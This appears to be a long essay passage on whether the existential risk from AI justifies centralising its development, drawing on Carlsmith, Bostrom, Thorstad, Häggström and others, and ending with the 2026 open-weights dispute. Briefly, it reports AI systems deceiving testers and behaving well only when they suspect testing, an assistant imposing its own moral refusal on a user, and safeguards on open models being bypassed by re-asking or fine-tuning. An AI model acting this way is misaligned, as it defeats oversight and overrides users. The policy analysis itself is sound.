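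Koçak and colleagues compare several pairs, including Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists who both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures after each advance in AI, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance after a failure. The comparison draws on guests from one podcast, who are not a fair sample of experts, and what they say in public may not be what persuaded them. Still, the finding suggests that evidence could narrow the dispute. It may do so slowly, since Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months and hardly converged.

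In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that people interpret the same evidence differently depending on what they think intelligence is. Researchers who think of it as one general capacity see each larger model as a step towards superintelligence, which they consider the main danger. Those who think of it as a collection of skills suited to particular settings expect many separate dangers, each with its own remedy. A single project with a single safety plan will make more sense to the first group.

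### From near-certain doom to scepticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued for years that superintelligence would be fatal, and they called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title implies that c is close to 100% for any project that succeeds, whoever owns it. On this view, merging the companies into a national project would save nobody if that project continued building superintelligence.

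As Carlsmith describes their position, they think that even the cleverest people alive could not make superintelligence safe. They therefore want development to halt until researchers have found ways to enhance human intelligence, and they want the enhanced humans to take over the problem then. They compare the effort required with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million personnel.

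At such high levels of risk, pluralism has almost no weight in the model. If c is 95%, carrying on as now is worth 0.048. A worldwide halt that reduced c to 50% would be worth 0.10 even if it made tyranny certain. The argument depends on the halt lasting long enough. Carlsmith expects that enhancing people's biological brains, and then waiting for those people to do the research, would take more than a decade. Some authority would have to police AI research everywhere throughout that time.

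The computer scientist David Krueger also has a high estimate, but he is more worried about the authority. He tells Mattila in an interview in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that human extinction is "more likely than not" on the present course. Yet he rejects government monitoring of what everyone does on every computer, because it would concentrate power dangerously and would probably fail. He would rather get rid of the giant data centres, the advanced chips and the means of making them, and leave people their ordinary computers. In the model's terms, he wants a large cut in c that worsens g only slightly.

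Mattila doubts that the downside would be small, since governments would still gain extraordinary authority over information and private business. He places the burden of proof on those who want to give them that authority. Under the model, with c at 50% and t at 0.2, advocates of centralising would have to show that their plan would cut the risk by more than about seven points, but not that doom is certain.

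Carlsmith thinks the existential risk from AI is serious but uncertain, and asks when slowing AI down would start to do more harm than good. He starts with an ideal case where everyone slows down together and the only downside is delay. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. He also assumes about a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which superintelligence might have prevented. To be worthwhile, another year of delay must therefore reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on which of these losses one counts. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

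In this calculation, how fast the risk is falling matters much more than its level. A 5% risk that is falling by two points a year is a good reason to wait, but a 50% risk that nobody knows how to reduce is not, unless the plan is never to build superintelligence. Carlsmith accordingly criticises advocates who treat restraint as worthwhile even if the risk is 1% or less, or who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety.

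In practice, restraint is imperfect, because governments can monitor chip factories and large data centres but not ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on AI with fewer chips. But to be sure that nobody was improving the algorithms in secret, governments would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". As a pause goes on, it probably achieves less and requires more intrusive enforcement.

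He worries most that restraint will concentrate power, particularly if it involves a single project, or one country or coalition that uses military dominance to impose the rules on everyone else. He also fears that democracies will lose ground to authoritarian states. He supports a serious effort to make restraint possible, but warns that these dangers could outweigh the benefits of the available forms of restraint, even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

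A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose another year of restraint would cut c by three percentage points and raise g from 10% to 15%, with t still at 0.2. If c starts at 50%, the value of the future rises from 0.460 to 0.466, so the extra year is worthwhile. If c starts at 20%, the value falls from 0.736 to 0.730. It would then be reasonable to end the restraint even though a one-in-five chance of disaster remained, provided that the alternatives were no better.

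Safety measures often don't require centralising AI development. For example, Carlsmith wants outside certification for AI companies, and the regulator need not control any AI itself. If such a regulator cut c from 50% to 45% and left g at 5%, the future would be worth 0.528, compared with 0.504 under the merger, even though the merger cuts c by twice as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor, at the sceptical end, call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. A 10% forecast of nuclear war is different, because no measurement could settle it in advance.

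Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger because organisations do not hand important decisions to an untested system. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that AI systems sometimes deceive the people testing them, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

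This argument assumes that tests can show how a system will behave later. Krueger says of one recent release that Anthropic was "pretty sure the models knew they were being tested". If a system behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, it could pass every stage of probation. The main factual disagreement between the sceptics and the pessimists is probably over whether people can detect such behaviour in a system cleverer than they are.

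For someone who puts c near zero, the model depends almost entirely on g, and centralising is the worse choice whenever a free future is better than tyranny. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar conflict. They argue that defending against a superintelligence would require central control, while defending against people who use AI for terrorism, to undermine democracy or to exploit others requires spreading power and resources. They worry more about the second threat. They also think that restricting AI to a few developers could make a catastrophe more likely, because one flaw in a model would expose the thousands of applications that depend on it, and only the developers' own staff would have the access needed for some safety research.

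In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that the loss of liberty would keep growing. Like Khanna, they think AI is harder to guard than uranium, and they expect rivals to match the leaders within months. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to keep extending its powers, first over AI and then over the next technology with both good and bad uses. They prefer to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. They accept that brief restrictions on new models could give defenders time to prepare.

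Most of these measures are useful whatever c is. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures they favour, such as encouraging competition and open release of models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

That concession matters to anyone who finds them persuasive but not certainly right. Someone who gives the pessimists a one-in-ten chance of being right, and would put c at 50% if they were, should set c at 5% in the model. If the risk is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, waiting also has some merit. Research may show whether the danger is real, and a government can merge companies later more easily than it can take power back from a project that has grown beyond its control. Waiting is sensible only if the evidence is likely to arrive before the disaster does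 and the government uses the time to prepare to act quickly.

### The kind of risk and the speed of progress

A single figure for c does not specify how the catastrophe would happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event on a very large scale, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative one builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. For example, disinformation might destroy trust in elections while cyberattacks damage the power grid and automation puts many people out of work. None of these would end civilisation alone or require a power-seeking AI.

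Centralising AI development mainly reduces decisive risk. Suppose c is 20% and centralising would remove 60% of any decisive risk but no accumulative risk. If all the risk is decisive, c falls to 8% and the value of the future rises slightly, from 0.768 to 0.773. If half the risk is accumulative, c falls only to 14% and the value drops to 0.722. So two people who both put c at 20% should give opposite advice on centralising if one thinks all the risk is decisive and the other thinks half of it is accumulative.

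Centralising could also make accumulative risk worse, through the shared flaws that worry Narayanan and Kapoor. Kasirzadeh includes mass surveillance and loss of trust in ruling institutions among the harms that build up, and both are also steps towards tyranny. A project that weakened the courts and the press might therefore raise both c and g. But competition drives some of the smaller harms, and a government might restrain them more easily if it had only one developer to deal with.

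Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list accumulative collapse as one of five separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe, along with AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and gradual disempowerment. The five rest on largely different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Someone who finds rogue superintelligence absurd may still have to put c well above zero, though for reasons that support a merger much less. Narayanan and Kapoor resist even this conclusion, because they regard slow social damage from AI as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

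The speed of AI progress complicates the balance further because it affects both dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute panel judged a deadly AI catastrophe this century five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, on a standard index of democracy. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected little change overall. But if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by then. Those who expected the most backsliding argued that fast progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

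This figure is not an estimate of g, because an authoritarian government in 2040 would fall far short of a permanent tyranny. But it does suggest that people who raise c because they expect AI to advance quickly should raise g as well. The effect on the case for centralising depends on how much g rises with centralising and how much it rises without. If rapid progress would give a private company's leaders almost as much unchecked power as a state project would, g might be 15% without centralising and 20% with it. The threshold for c would then fall from 12.5% to about 4.5%. But if rapid progress made a single project far more dominant than any one of several competitors, g might be 15% without centralising and 40% with it, and the threshold would rise to about 23%.

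It also matters whether centralising speeds up or slows down AI development. A slower project could reduce both dangers by giving legislatures, courts and safety researchers longer to prepare, while a faster one could increase them. Carlsmith similarly argues that restraint could give societies time to build checks and balances for a world with advanced AI.

### Does the danger pass?

The model gives a free future a value of 1 regardless of how long it would last. Many people who care about existential risk assume that the future could last millions of years, and conclude that even a tiny cut in today's risk is worth almost any present sacrifice, including a loss of freedom. Thorstad argues that this conclusion does not follow if the risk is high and stays high.

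He begins with a model that he credits to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Summed over all centuries, the expected value is v(1 − r)/r. The expected future is therefore worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

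Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries, so each gains half a century. Eliminating this century's risk would gain one century, however high the risk had been.

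This leaves the earlier comparisons between c and g unchanged, provided that a tyranny would last as long as humanity, because a longer future makes extinction and permanent tyranny worse in the same proportion. But under constant risk, present losses, including losses of liberty, count for much more than they would if an almost endless future were at stake. If centralising removed a fifth of this century's risk, it would gain a fifth of a century's value. A loss of freedom that made life in this century a quarter worse would outweigh that gain, even if the freedom later returned.

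*High risk, low reward* considers several ways of avoiding this result. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth still gains only half of the present century's value. Reducing the risk in later centuries as well does not help much either. An institution that abolished all extinction risk for N centuries would gain N centuries of value. It would have to last for an enormous time to be worth vastly more, and opponents of centralisation most fear an authority over AI that could never be removed. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán adds to this kind of model, among other things, how long an effort's effects persist.

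The most promising solution is the idea of a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. The table uses Thorstad's figures to show the gain, in centuries of present value, from an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
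|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Under constant risk, the same action would gain 0.1. The gain is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the safety that follows is nearly complete. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so a slightly safer first century makes little difference.

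Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so neatly. One hope is that humanity will become wiser or more united. He replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as each of them does. That would give it more reason to prevent extinction, but nowhere near enough to reduce the risk to the levels in the table. Another hope, which Leopold Aschenbrenner has turned into an economic model, is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the gravest risks come more from technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

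*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that a model that assumes constant risk doesn't fit AI. Nuclear war can happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligence may be more like a dangerous crossing that survivors need not make again. It may also turn out to be impossible, in which case that danger never existed.

According to the reply, even a 5% or 10% chance of lasting safety makes a large difference to the value of reducing risk now. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the case in the table where the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, and a 90% chance to constant risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times as much as under constant risk alone. Thorstad's result is correct for his model, but it should not persuade anyone who is unsure which model applies.

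The later risk could be this low if AI put civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other existential risk, a possibility Thorstad mentions but does not examine. The reply to him also relies partly on this idea, suggesting that a benign singleton might neutralise the remaining dangers for good. If so, centralising might both reduce c and multiply the value of everything that came afterwards. But a singleton can do this only if it is permanent, which means that any tyranny it imposed would be permanent too.

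Lasting safety might not need a singleton. People might learn how to make AI reliably safe and build strong enough defences against its misuse, after which many independent powers could use AI. A single project would then be needed only until the knowledge was available, and its founders could give it a fixed end date. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that several of the five dangers they identify could arise long after the first AGI. If new dangers keep appearing, anyone who wants a single authority to manage them will have to defend a permanent one, along with its value of g.

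## May survival override every other value?

A permanent authority would be easy to defend if survival outranked every other good. Bostrom comes close to ranking it that high with maxipok, a rule of thumb that people acting out of impersonal concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule protects liberty more than it may seem to, because a world tyranny that never ended would itself be an existential catastrophe. But it gives no weight to permanent losses that are less than drastic.

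### What maxipok leaves out

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the Maxipok rule with a thought experiment. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, creating a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also lock in a less diverse and more authoritarian society, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. Maxipok recommends the world government, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

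Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if people do avoid it. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, its total effect is

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The world government gains 0.01 on the first term and loses 0.05 on the second. Maxipok looks only at the first.

Ignoring the second term would be harmless if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Some people expect this because they think any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is good and pursue it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might discover it and not care, or might avoid finding out to keep his present aims. Others think value has an upper limit that any large and happy society would nearly reach. Forethought answers that there seems to be no matching limit on how bad a future can be, so futures could still differ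 enormously in how much suffering they contain. Different groups might also divide the resources of space and use their shares well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares the value of ensuring survival with the value of improving the future if humanity survives. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that its future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best feasible value, while perfecting the future that survivors get would gain 72%. Raising the quality of that future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the risk. MacAskill suspects that improving the future is harder than protecting it, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly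 similar priority.

This result depends mostly on the 10% figure. If we instead expected survivors to get a future 90% as good as possible, guaranteeing survival would add 18%, while perfecting that future would add only 8%.

MacAskill's near-term goal is "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open. Dividing power does not by itself raise the expected value of the future, even though this goal seems to favour pluralism. If every potential ruler has a 10% chance of holding good values, the expected value is the same whether one rules everything or ten each rule a tenth. Pluralism raises it only if the groups learn from one another, if they can trade so that each gets more of what it cares about, or if the people most likely to seize sole power have worse values than most. All three conditions seem plausible, but none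 is certain.

### Can liberty be weighed against safety?

These calculations assume that enough of some other good can outweigh a loss of liberty. Robert Nozick rejects this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He regards rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. On this view, a government may not imprison one innocent person to prevent two wrongful imprisonments elsewhere. Similarly, saving more liberty than it destroyed would not be enough to justify a surveillance system.

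Side constraints rule out only part of the centralising programme. Monitoring everybody's private computer plausibly violates their rights, but forbidding a company to train a model that might kill people plausibly doesn't. Nozick does think that those who ban a risky activity should compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. Confiscating the company would be much harder to reconcile with his view than stopping the training run.

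John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives basic liberties priority over economic gains. A society may restrict them only for the sake of liberty, so a government could not justify suspending elections on the grounds that a single AI project would make everyone richer. This priority applies only once a society is developed enough for people to exercise these liberties effectively, and it covers a short list that includes conscience, speech and the vote but not the ownership of industry. It therefore protects a critic of an AI project much more firmly than it protects an AI company's independence.

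Rawls lets a government limit freedom of conscience to preserve public order, provided it reasonably expects harm, based on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. A demonstration that a model can help novices make a weapon might meet that standard, while a disputed forecast of AI takeover might not.

Few people think rights should be upheld if everybody would die as a result. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, hold that they may. In their view, we must respect rights until doing so would cause more than a certain amount of harm, and beyond that point consequences determine what we should do.

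Extinction would pass any such threshold for overriding rights, but AI policies can only change its probability. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million of the world's eight billion people on average, yet 99 times out of 100 it makes no difference. If the threshold counts expected deaths, remote dangers will override rights all the time. Requiring the danger to be likely as well means choosing a second cut-off, which will look as arbitrary as the first.

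Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may override the rights of innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an exceptionally horrifying kind. He thinks Britain's bombing of German cities may have met this test while a Nazi victory seemed close. Most of the civilians it killed died later, when the bombing no longer met the test.

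Jeremy Waldron objects to the image of a balance itself. After the attacks of September 2001, many people said that the balance between liberty and security had to shift. Waldron replied in *Security and Liberty* (2003) that talk of a balance hides who loses and who gains. A majority tends to make itself safer by reducing the liberty of a minority, and rarely by reducing everyone's. With AI, the heaviest losses might fall on researchers under surveillance and on countries shut out of the project, while its member countries gained protection and power.

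Waldron adds that reducing people's liberty usually increases the state's power, which also endangers their security. He also asks whether the promised security will arrive. Frightened people may want their government to do something drastic, and may feel better once it has, whether or not it reduced the threat. Seizing the AI companies would be very visible but would achieve little if the research then moved abroad. Hardly anyone disputes that extinction is worse than a loss of liberty, but an advocate of seizure also has to show that it would make people safer.

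### The cost of waiting

A centralised slowdown would also delay whatever good advanced AI might do. How much this matters depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible over the whole future. Because galaxies last for billions of years, this person would accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

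In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive today, setting aside future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and safe superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

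The choice need not be between now and never, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's simplest timing model gives the best wait as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the chance of disaster if people launched today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay. The formula gives these waits:

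| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short pause. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years only if the death rate stays constant. Carlsmith uses the actual rate, 0.75%, though this will rise among people now alive as they age. If the risk of disaster is 20%, the model justifies a year's wait only if it cuts that risk by about 1.9 percentage points. At the actual death rate, a cut of about half a point would justify the first year.

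Bostrom also considers that people may value their thousandth year less than their fortieth. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Allowing for this lengthens the waits somewhat. The old, the sick and the very poor also have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many moral theories recommend, would therefore generally favour going faster. Waldron asks who loses and who gains, and here the people who would lose most by waiting are often those with the least power.

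In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study, and then slows as they solve the easier problems. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He stresses that his models leave out important considerations and do not settle policy.

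The longtermist is much more willing to delay AI, but has more reason to fear the authority that enforces the delay, since permanently losing even 5% of the future's value would outweigh a one-percentage-point cut in risk. Someone who cares only about people now alive also has reason to fear that authority, because if AI did extend those people's lives to 1,400 years, they could spend most of that time under whatever government the slowdown had created.

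Bostrom thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause. A leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions needs no new enforcement powers, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium might exempt military projects, which would reduce public oversight and make a coup easier. A tightly enforced world ban would avoid some of this but could become permanent. Whoever was in charge might always think it better to launch next year than this year, particularly if decision-makers remained healthy enough to wait. Competition would probably end these delays, but a single project or world authority would have no rivals.

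### Who may decide?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these calculations leave out consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's timing paper, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also doubts that Bostrom's models capture what people want, since many people care about humanity's future and would not accept a large risk of extinction in return for a very long life.

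The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Häggström accepts that a technology affecting everybody cannot require each person's consent, as medical treatment does, because one objector could then veto any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his reply to Bostrom, he proposes that, at minimum, a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

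Majority consent is a weaker principle than the one that makes the taxi example persuasive. If imposing a risk of death on people violates their rights, 60% of humanity cannot waive those rights for the other 40%. A vote can show at most that the decision procedure counted everyone. Counting everyone is still a serious demand, and it applies equally to centralisation. Most of the world's people would have no vote in an American or allied project, and would not have agreed to live under the power it might acquire. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that AI companies impose both their risks and their vision of the future without consent, but a government that took over those companies could do the same.

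Steingrüber and Baum's *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) explains why a sole developer would need an especially strong justification for its choice of values. Suppose an AI assistant refuses on moral grounds to buy meat for its user. The people who set its values have not coerced the user if he can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop himself, but they may have if their assistant is his only practical way to buy food. A choice of values that is acceptable from one of five developers can therefore be illegitimate from a monopolist.

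Steingrüber and Baum doubt that a vote would fully solve this problem. The rules of any vote already contain moral assumptions that some people reject, and the values everyone shares may be too few to guide an AI. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

The two demands for consent can also conflict. If the world has agreed neither to superintelligence nor to an authority strong enough to prevent it, then nobody may build superintelligence or set up that authority. But unless every developer stops voluntarily, either a developer will impose superintelligence on everyone else or an authority will impose a halt. A temporary halt seems the smaller imposition, because people can still agree to superintelligence later but can't withdraw their agreement after extinction. However, patients who die during the halt can't benefit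 from a later agreement.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp extend the complaint to the experts who define the danger. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that existing ways of studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm, partly because they fail to account for the dangers of taking exceptional measures against catastrophe. In a version published in 2024, they describe the dominant school as "techno-utopian". They say it defines existential risk by the loss of vast future value, on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. They call this undemocratic because the field claims to speak for humanity and its views suit elites who are themselves adding to the risk.

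Their objection has little force against the claim that AI might kill everyone, since people of almost any moral outlook want to prevent that. It has much more force when the definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. If humanity decided never to build superintelligence and lived contentedly on Earth for as long as it could, someone who expected superintelligence to fill the galaxies with happy lives would have to call that decision an existential catastrophe. An authority that accepted this definition could overrule the voters and justify doing so as protecting them. Giving the public the final say would prevent this, but the public can also be wrong about the risk, and future generations have no vote.

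### Powers that expire

People who disagree about whether survival may override every other value may still accept a limited, temporary power. These limits let them correct a mistake and give the holder less opportunity for abuse. If an authority had a 2% chance each year of making itself irremovable, the chance that it had done so would be about 10% after five years and 64% after fifty. Forethought recommends reauthorisation clauses, under which major laws and treaties lapse unless their makers renew them.

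Constitutional theorists have long thought about how a state can grant exceptional powers and still take them back. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for no more than six months to deal with particular crises. Clinton Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) drew on Rome and on modern democracies to list requirements for emergency powers, including that the people who will hold them must not decide when the emergency begins or ends. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it never allows torture or slavery.

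In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. After a short initial period, a legislative majority would have to approve the emergency for two months. Each further two months would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A fifth of the legislature could therefore end a long emergency. For AI, this would strongly protect against a government that exaggerated the danger, but it could also end a pause while the danger was still real.

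AI fits these designs badly. A war usually ends visibly, but the danger from AI would continue for as long as anyone could improve the algorithms. The holders of emergency powers would therefore always have an argument for renewing their powers. To judge whether the danger had passed, legislators would need evidence, much of which would be secret and held by the project asking for more time. Closing the project would not erase its models or what its staff had learned.

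The greatest difficulty is enforcing a time limit on power. Rome's six-month limit on dictators worked for centuries, but it did not stop Sulla from becoming dictator without a time limit after his army had taken the city. AI could give an authority forces as loyal as Sulla's without it having to win over any soldiers. Forethought describes how a short-lived dictatorship might last. A ruler secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways of keeping it for twenty more, and gains AGI before those years run out, after which he might never have to leave.

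An expiry date is much more credible on a power to stop AI development than on a power to carry it out. An office empowered to halt large training runs for two years would not have superintelligence when its mandate ended, so courts, voters and soldiers could probably still close it, unless it had also built a system for watching everyone. A project given two years to build superintelligence might have it by then, which could make the project much harder to close.

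## Should the most capable models be released openly?

Open release spreads AI more widely than selling access does, but it makes mistakes much harder to correct. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, just as a legislature can let an emergency power lapse. Nobody can recall a model's weights (its trained parameters) once strangers have downloaded them, so a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

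### What a release gives and what it forecloses

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can study its internal workings as well as its answers, as some safety research requires. They can train it further, perhaps for a language or profession that its maker neglected. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Customers of closed models lack that security: when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, customers worldwide lost access to them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

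Most developers who publish weights keep their training data to themselves, so outsiders can study the finished model but cannot reproduce it.

A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, ban users, strengthen safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after an open release these options "are lost permanently". Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often train the refusals away. The institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, and got past its occasional refusals by asking again. Tse and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data, and that a developer's later corrections reach only those who choose to install them.

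Removing dangerous material from the training data may be a more lasting safeguard, because the model never learns it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence for this but describes safeguards for open models overall as immature.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model whose weights it planned to publish. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that officials in Washington were considering action against open models. The options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, training one model on another's outputs.

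Eight days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. But it argues that closed models are not safe by default either, since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few closed models, it says, would leave society with "a small number of single points of failure".

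This is a good argument for having several suppliers, but a weaker one for publishing weights. If thousands of businesses build on one open model, they all share its flaws, and nobody can make them install a correction. Openness does help if a supplier closes or cuts off its customers, because those customers can keep using their copies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, was released.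 He rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and feared that the reverse would be true in biology. He accepted that the testing would have to include China, and thought China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

The two sides disagree more about when evidence of harm must be available than about bans. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means harms people have already suffered, the evidence will come too late to withdraw the model responsible. If a convincing laboratory demonstration would be enough, the letter's position is fairly close to Amodei's.

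Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, Hugging Face hosts such models, and many other signatories buy AI and would like it to be cheaper. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its proposals on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies but says this was never his goal. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

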